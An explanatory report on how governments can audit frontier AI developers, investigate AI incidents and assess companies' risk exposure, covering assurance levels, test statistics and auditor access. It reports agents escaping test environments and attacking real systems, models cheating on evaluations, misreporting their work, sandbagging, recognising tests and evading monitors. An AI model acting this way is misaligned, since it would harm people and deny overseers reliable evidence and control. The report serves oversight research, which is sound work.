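# Government capacity to audit AI systems, investigate AI incidents and assess companies' risk exposure

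## Public bodies that oversee AI companies and what they need to know

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, governments have set up or assigned public bodies to check on them. Some of these bodies test models before release, others receive reports when something goes wrong, and a few can order a company to hand over evidence. Government capacity here means such a body's ability to find things out for itself instead of taking the company's word. The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee to the UK's minister for AI, asked what rules existed for reporting such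 events and whether the minister thought them adequate.

### Where the evidence sits

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. They then train it further on graded tasks and on examples of how it should behave. Throughout this process, staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Employees often use a new model internally, to write code or run experiments, well before its public release. Some developers release a model by keeping the weights on servers they control and letting customers send inputs and read outputs, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

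Much of this use now involves agents. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, describes agents that worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement after they were given a task. The closest equivalent to a flight recorder for an AI incident is the transcript, a log made by the software around the model. It can include every action the agent took and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote along the way.

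Developers hold almost all of the material that public bodies need to oversee them, including model weights, training records, transcripts and unpublished test results. Publishing the weights only partly solves this. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists government evaluations of such models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. But weights don't show how training went or what an agent did in the company's own test environment. Auditors therefore have to get evidence from the firm whose claims they are checking, which *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, calls a "perennial information problem".

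*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts AI safety with car safety. The US road safety agency can crash-test cars with dummies inside and publish the results because the cars are on sale. According to Narayan, all the AI incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 arose in testing or development environments. An agency that could test only products already on sale would have been unable to test the systems involved.

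### Audit, investigation and exposure assessment

What a public body needs from that store of evidence depends on whether it is trying to find out if a company meets a standard, why a particular event happened, or how much harm the company could cause. People often use "audit" for any of these. Stein and colleagues deliberately use the word to cover evaluation, inspection and monitoring, which suits their question of who should do the work. The broad term is less suited to describing the work itself, because the tasks require different evidence and can lead to different conclusions about the same company.

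An audit is an independent check of a system or company against stated criteria, and it ends in a reasoned conclusion. For example, a model's score on a hacking test is only an evaluation result until someone decides what score is too high.

An investigation reconstructs one event and its causes. The event may be an incident, in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, or a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Some official definitions are narrower. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator had set. ("Super intelligence"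 is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. This distinction makes sense at the end of an investigation but is hard to apply at the start, when investigators often still have to find out whether someone tampered with the agent.

An exposure assessment estimates the harm a company could cause or suffer through AI, taking into account how likely that harm is and how good the company's safeguards are. It covers the whole company and can be done before any incident has occurred. The assessor would want to know how capable the company's models are, how many AI agents it runs internally and what they can access, which hospitals or banks depend on its product, and whether it could pay for the damage.

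The summer's incidents show how much the results of an audit, an investigation and a risk assessment can differ. Narayan told Parliament that in each case the organisations affected had met the cybersecurity standards of their own jurisdictions, so any of them would presumably have passed an audit against those standards a week earlier. A firm can also fail an audit over missing paperwork and pose very little danger. Even a flawless investigation of one agent doesn't establish whether the company is running fifty more like it with the same permissions.

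### The kinds of body, and which of them can compel

Most of the institutions that could take on these tasks are older than the AI industry.

- A regulator enforces rules that a legislature has made. It can usually demand documents and impose penalties.
- An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory powers.
- An accident investigation board, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, works out why a crash happened and recommends changes. It does not punish anyone, on the theory that witnesses then speak more freely.
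- A financial supervisor, such as the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, keeps watch on individual firms and asks whether each could survive a bad year. Of all these jobs it is the closest to an exposure assessment.
- A national audit office checks how the government itself spends money and runs its programmes, so it would normally examine the AI regulator and not the AI company.
- An attorney general or prosecutor takes lawbreakers to court, mostly after the harm, and can obtain evidence by subpoena or warrant.

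Four existing bodies matter most for frontier developers. They differ in their compulsory power, which is the legal authority to demand evidence, entry or testimony, with a penalty for refusal. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has this power. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) lists its powers as information requests, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risk, and fines. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

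The UK AI Security Institute can only ask AI companies to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but states that it "is not a regulator". According to the report, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

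Its American counterpart, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in the same position. The center's web page, titled with its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

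California splits oversight of frontier AI developers between two offices. SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The office receives these reports but has no role in inspecting companies. The state attorney general can sue developers that break the law.

Public bodies can get useful information from AI developers by asking for it, because developers also benefit from cooperating. Governments know things about weapons and hostile states that no company does, and can build tests around that knowledge. But a company is probably least willing to cooperate just after a serious incident, when its lawyers are worried about liability and the public body most needs the AI system's transcripts.

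### How the present arrangement came about

AI safety institutes were the first of these bodies, and their founders intended them to study AI before anyone regulated it. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged developers to publish their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) grew out of commitments made there, and Narayan calls it the first body of its kind in the world. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said companies' own testing was not enough, because developers' safety research had no common standard of quality and only governments could run tests that drew on very sensitive national security knowledge. It also said governments could not regulate AI well until they understood it better. The United States founded its own institute within NIST at about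 the same time, also on a voluntary basis.

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the US Commerce Department, went further and called for independent audits of AI systems. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* reports that its head, Alan Davidson, wanted the government to require them for the highest-risk systems, modeled on the financial audits of public companies. Davidson also warned that a working audit system could take years, partly because it would need a workforce of AI auditors. Congress has not required such audits.

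In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American body had its present name, CAISSI, by October 2026. A US executive order of June 2026 added a second, classified track for judging models' hacking abilities. Participation in this track is also voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

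The EU chose to legislate, and its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages (European Commission, *Safer and more transparent AI*, 2026). On 2 August 2026, the AI Office could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This came within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, though legislators had set the date long before. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in the same week that the White House had settled its testing framework, which was still voluntary.

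Britain has since moved a little towards firmer powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October 2026 to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen. Narayan had already announced £115 million for two programmes, one of which is meant to build a government team that can respond to incidents with agents.

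### What capacity consists of

The capacity to oversee AI companies has five components, and a public body needs all of them at the same time: authority, access, expertise, equipment and independence. Authority, the component that parliaments debate, is the legal right to demand evidence and act on it. Access means getting that evidence in practice, through a working login, the actual files and engineers who answer questions. Expertise means staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Equipment includes computing power, secure rooms and the software to run and examine models. Independence means freedom from the company and from politicians who would prefer a different finding. Stein and colleagues use "capacity" more narrowly, for staff and money, and treat competence, access and independence as separate qualities of an auditor. The wider sense is more useful here because a surplus of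 one component does little to make up for the lack of another.

Suppose a developer's AI agent moves money out of a customer's account without being told to. The agency that investigates has legal powers set by statute, and the company hands over the model's weights and 300,000 transcripts on demand. The agency's engineers are good, none of them has ties to the company, and no minister can edit their report. But they don't have a secure computing cluster large enough to run the model. They can read what the agent did, but they cannot repeat the situation a hundred times to see whether it does the same thing again, or whether a badly worded instruction was to blame. Renting machines may not solve this, since several of the big cloud providers own stakes in frontier developers. The engineers therefore ask the company to run the tests. The company chooses the settings and reports that the behaviour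 was a fluke. That may be true, but the agency cannot check, so its official report rests on the company's own finding.

It is hard to name a real body that has all five. The EU AI Office has the authority, but a study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found its projected staff and budget inadequate for the job. The UK institute has nearly the opposite problem. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that wants a dedicated regulator with power to compel access, credits the UK institute with world-class technical capacity but faults its reliance on companies' goodwill. The UK institute is also not fully independent, since it investigated itself after one of the summer's incidents arose in its own testing.

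The American center is the weakest of the three. ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, though NIST still issues guidance in the center's name, including the October practices on incidents. More worryingly, two former officials who spoke anonymously claim that the administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The center's published mission already mixes testing with advocacy, since it includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Some people welcome the closer tie to the president because it might bring more prominence and perhaps more funding. If they are right, the center would gain equipment and expertise but lose independence, which would make its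 findings harder to trust.

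## What an AI audit is and what it can establish

An AI audit consists of a subject, criteria to judge it by, evidence, an auditor who is independent of the company, and a conclusion with a stated level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the evidence justifies. For example, if a developer has promised never to release a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon, the subject might be the model it plans to release next month. The criteria would come from the promise, once "help" and "novice" had been defined. The auditor could use test results, records of who approved the release, and interviews with the staff who ran the tests as evidence. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no sign that the model could give such help, which is a much weaker claim than that it can't.

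*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from several dozen researchers, divides the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring the company's systems and practices against a standard. A company that accurately describes its weak safeguards can do well on verification and badly on evaluation.

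An evaluation gives an auditor evidence but not a verdict. An inspection is narrower than an audit. An inspector checks a particular thing on a particular day, such as whether the servers that hold the weights are behind a locked door. Certification is a formal declaration, usually based on an audit, that something conforms to a standard, and the public tends to see only whether it was granted. It suits products that stay the same after they are certified, but AI products keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An internal audit team, made up of employees who check other employees' work, may see more than any outsider, but the company pays the team and decides who reads its findings.

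### A model, a product or a whole company

"We audited the AI" can mean at least three things. An audit of a model examines its weights and what the model can do. An audit of a product also covers the filters, instructions, tools and memory that the developer has put around the model. An audit of a company covers all its models, the computers they run on, and the people who decide what to train and release.

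Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should cover the whole company, because an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. A developer usually has many models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the public chatbot well controlled has learned little about the others. Even a single product can change while its weights stay the same, for instance when engineers relax a filter or connect a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still carry it out in pieces as an agent. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Finally, a company may guard its public service well but its weights badly, and a thief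 who copies the weights can run the model without any of the service's safeguards.

For these reasons the auditor also needs to examine hardware and governance. If a company can't account for a large block of its computing time, it may be hiding a training run, or it may not know what its staff are doing. Interviews can reveal whether the person who signs off on releases has ever refused one.

The drawback of the wider audit is that its criteria are less precise. An auditor can set a pass mark for a hacking test much more easily than for a safety culture, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no standard way yet exists to combine all these findings into one assessment of a company's risk. A public body that wants a conclusion it can defend in court may well prefer the narrower audit.

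### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance to show how confident they are in their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to do the same for AI audits. The levels are meant for private auditors, but a government could use them too. A high level means that the auditor is very confident in its findings, which may be that the company's safeguards are very poor.

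| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor must see | What the auditor does | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Inputs and outputs of several versions of one system, with filters on and off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | Runs private tests for dangerous abilities; tries to break safeguards; interviews key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
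| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety documents; past incidents | Repeats some of the company's own tests; looks for deliberate underperformance; checks that customers get the model under audit | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights and internal computations of every model; training data; any decision or process | Monitors models and computing use continuously; reviews major decisions as they happen | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware |
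| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Sends in several separate teams; makes unannounced inspections; tests chips for tampering | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

The rows differ mostly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered, but still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor assumes only that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant for situations like an arms control treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat.

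The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That seems a sensible place to start. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it can't rule out fraud, and a government might be least willing to assume good faith after a serious incident. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Those dates warrant some caution, because several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would presumably do more of that work if the proposal were adopted.

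Companies can also refuse to give auditors evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds evidence without a good reason. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by withholding evidence.

### What state auditors already do

National audit offices have started to examine AI, but so far mainly how their own governments use it. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the European association of these offices, compares how prepared twelve countries are for AI. Israel's audit office coordinated the work, and the offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland took part.

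The project ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The offices chose nine topics by vote: national strategies, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, data, government projects, staff and local-language software. They turned these into more than 92 yes-or-no, numerical and open-ended questions. They sorted the open-ended answers into common categories because the countries used different terms for similar things. Not every office got an answer to every question.

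All the countries reported having a body responsible for AI oversight, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All of them were short of AI experts and relied on outside providers for computing. Many governments said AI had made them more productive, but they tended to measure efficiency and paid less attention to risk, service quality or how well the models worked. The auditors found that awareness of data leaks was common but mandatory protections were less so.

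The exercise's method would work quite well for private developers. A regulator could put the same questions to five companies, sort the answers in the same way, and see which company was the outlier. An audit office could also use the method on the AI regulator itself, since an outside auditor can spot the problem when a government has named an oversight body but given it no guidelines or experts.

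Much of the rest doesn't apply to audits of frontier developers. Private developers are normally outside an audit office's mandate, and frontier developers have written many of their own safety criteria, whereas governments publish strategies and budgets that an auditor can hold them to. None of the nine topics covered what a particular frontier model does when someone tries to misuse it. An auditor can reasonably find out whether a ministry has a security policy by asking, but asking a developer whether its model can deceive its testers is much less reliable, because the developer may not know.

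### What a clean test result proves

Auditors often report that they tested a model many times and nothing went wrong. How much that proves depends first on the number of trials. If the model fails on a fixed share *p* of tasks and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

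If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To lower that upper bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure.

Small tests can miss fairly common behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously overstated its success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. An auditor who ran 100 independent trials would have a 13% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time.

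The bound also doesn't hold when trials aren't independent. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios, each run 20 times, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the auditor effectively has 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%. If the runs of a scenario are only moderately alike (a correlation of 0.5), the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3%. A leaked answer can similarly spoil many trials at once. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a web-search test whose answers had spread to public pages. In some cases the model identified the test and decrypted the answers.

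Companies can also choose which results to show. If a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one completes 1,000 trials without a failure. The developer could then report only that version's result, and every figure in the report would be accurate.

Another weak point is the scoring, because auditors can only count the failures they notice. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Models sometimes exploited a flaw in a task instead of solving it, which a careless scorer would count as a success. Cheating can also be hard to recognise. For example, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a short and admittedly tentative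 study on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reviewed runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at first suspected the grader of making mistakes, but the model had in fact misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

Even flawless scoring won't help if the test tasks don't resemble real use, since the bound applies only to the kind of task the auditor sampled. If 2% of customer requests are unlike anything in the test, the model could fail on all of them, and its overall failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% even after 1,000 clean trials. More trials of the same kind would not reduce that 2%.

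### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that copies real use in every detail may differ from it if the model can tell that it is being tested. UK AISI tested models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

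The 96% figure counts the cases in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it acted on that suspicion. The figure alone doesn't establish that the model can tell tests from real work. An auditor would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion when it is helping a real customer.

The institute's main subject was monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Auditors depend on this too, since they read the same transcripts. 凤凰网 gives the details:

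- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about six minutes.
- Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
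- Researchers told models to try to get out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 succeeded unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the runs in which it refused, which were 64% of the total, and the developer's safeguards were off.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties useful for monitoring were weakening faster than they had expected. Developers broadly agree. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI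 study, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models' written reasoning to become a poorer guide as the models get more capable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind as calling Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though the company still finds the reasoning legible. The paper proposes that developers regularly publish a few standard indicators so that outsiders can follow the trend.

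#### Are audits of such models worthless?

If a model behaves well because it suspects an audit, the auditor learns only how it behaves during audits. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the safety organisation Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment, probably in the same case.

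Some direct evidence shows that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. In one test environment, peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

However, test awareness doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or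 wrong. This fits peralice's result fairly well, since the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks the auditor wants than on whether it suspects an audit.

This leaves auditors with an error whose direction they don't know. In the report published with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal computations and linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found little or no estimate in the report of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

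Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even when the model believes it is being tested, because that belief can be wrong. In the UK institute's own incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the incident, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper concludes that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

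Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It called the result encouraging but did not conclude that the models would never do so, partly because they might have recognised that they were being tested. To be more confident, an auditor needs evidence beyond how a model behaves in tests.

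One option is to look for evidence inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception can no longer rely on inputs and outputs alone. With access to a model's internal computations, researchers can look for signs that it suspects a test, even if it never writes this down. They can also try to suppress the suspicion and see how the model behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study in which this made the model behave more as it would in real use. It also warns that the detectors can react to a prompt's format rather than to recognition of a test, so an auditor should look for several measurements that agree.

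Auditors can also study records of real use, as Zhang did, where there is no staged test for the model to recognise. The weakness is that the model is already in use by then, though a developer's records of internal use could help before a public release. Auditors who rely on searching such records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's testing records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff noticed only while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

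The remaining option is to audit the company's process, which depends much less on what the model believes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that assessors check which agent activity a developer monitors, test whether the monitors catch misuse, and read a sample of the transcripts that the monitors flagged. Developers' own staff review only part of what their systems flag, so the sample might include transcripts that nobody at the company has read. A good result would mean that the company would probably notice if its model misbehaved, which is useful to know even if the model's intentions remain unclear. Assessors should also look at how the company built its tests. The IAPS policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the software for the models' own evaluations.

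## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor who can only send a model questions cannot look inside it, search records of its use or check how the company built its tests. Developers often offer auditors less access than they ask for, so a public body needs to know which refusals matter. People have mostly argued about this from principle. The most systematic measurements so far come from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which simulated audits with different amounts of access and compared the results.

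### The kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied terms from software testing to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings. White-box access reveals all of them and lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. The paper also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for data, documents and other information about how the developer built and uses the system. The table divides these categories more finely.

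| Access | What the auditor gets | A question that the row above can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Does the model explain how to make a nerve agent when someone asks? |
| Output probabilities | The probability the model gave to each possible next word | How likely was a harmful answer that the model didn't happen to give? |
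| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes between input and output | Do those numbers look different when the model lies? |
| Weights | The ability to run, alter and fine-tune the model freely | Could the model do a task it now fails, after a little more training? |
| Training data | The text and examples the model learned from | Which examples taught it this behaviour? |
| Documents and logs | Internal test results, release decisions, records of use | Did the company know about the problem before release? |
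| Interviews | Answers from the staff who did the work | Why did the manager who approved the release set a warning aside? |
| Time | Weeks instead of days | Does a surprising result survive a second, better test? |

An auditor who has a model's weights can also read its activations and output probabilities, because they can run the model however they like. The other kinds of access don't include one another in this way. An auditor could have the weights but no access to internal emails, or could interview employees without having any access to the model.

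An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities can multiply the probabilities of each successive word in a particular harmful answer to get the chance that the model would produce exactly that answer. If the chance is one in ten million, the auditor can learn this from one calculation, while an auditor who could only collect outputs would need tens of millions of attempts to see the answer. The auditor has to think of the wording first, however.

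Auditors need enough time with a model, and companies sometimes give them little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest assessments in the paper's survey of practice lasted more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can debug a test and run it again. This also protects the company, since a faulty test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

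The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that would define it: black-box access and minimal information for a minor update; grey-box access and substantial information for a large increase in ability; and white-box access and comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, rather than what the auditor can see.

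### The argument that black-box access is not enough

According to Casper and colleagues, as of early 2024 the publicly known outside audits of the leading private models relied mainly on black-box access. Some in the industry opposed giving auditors more. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated.

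The argument against relying on black-box audits, in which auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs, starts from the number of possible inputs, which is too large for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) and the strange strings of text that get past a model's safeguards. Black-box auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they don't know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. A developer who finds out the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking a language model why it gave an answer doesn't help much either, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

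An auditor with white-box access can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for failures step by step instead of guessing. Researchers have used this method on open models to develop attacks that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model, which can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer's safety training only suppressed.

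White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but an untested prompt might still reveal pandering. A white-box auditor has stronger evidence if they find nothing in the model's activations that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, because the model's answers can hardly depend on a difference that its activations don't reflect.

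In the same year, Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access. They pointed out that it provides concrete evidence about the system, that it works whatever the system's design, and that an AI system is easy to query repeatedly. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

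The 2024 case for white-box access mostly concerns which techniques become available to auditors, but having more techniques may not lead them to more correct conclusions. Testing whether it does requires audits in which the right answer is known.

### Contests with a known answer

In an auditing game, one team builds a flaw into a model, and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues point out that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model from outside failed.

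That result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and four teams. The losing team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which a public body should ask for. Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers had AI agents play it many times for *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents did so in 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning, so both kinds of access seem to have mattered. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the scores.

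*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder auditing game, run by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations. It tested whether auditors can catch sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. A "red team" prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose, and the other three did not but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors, such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers.

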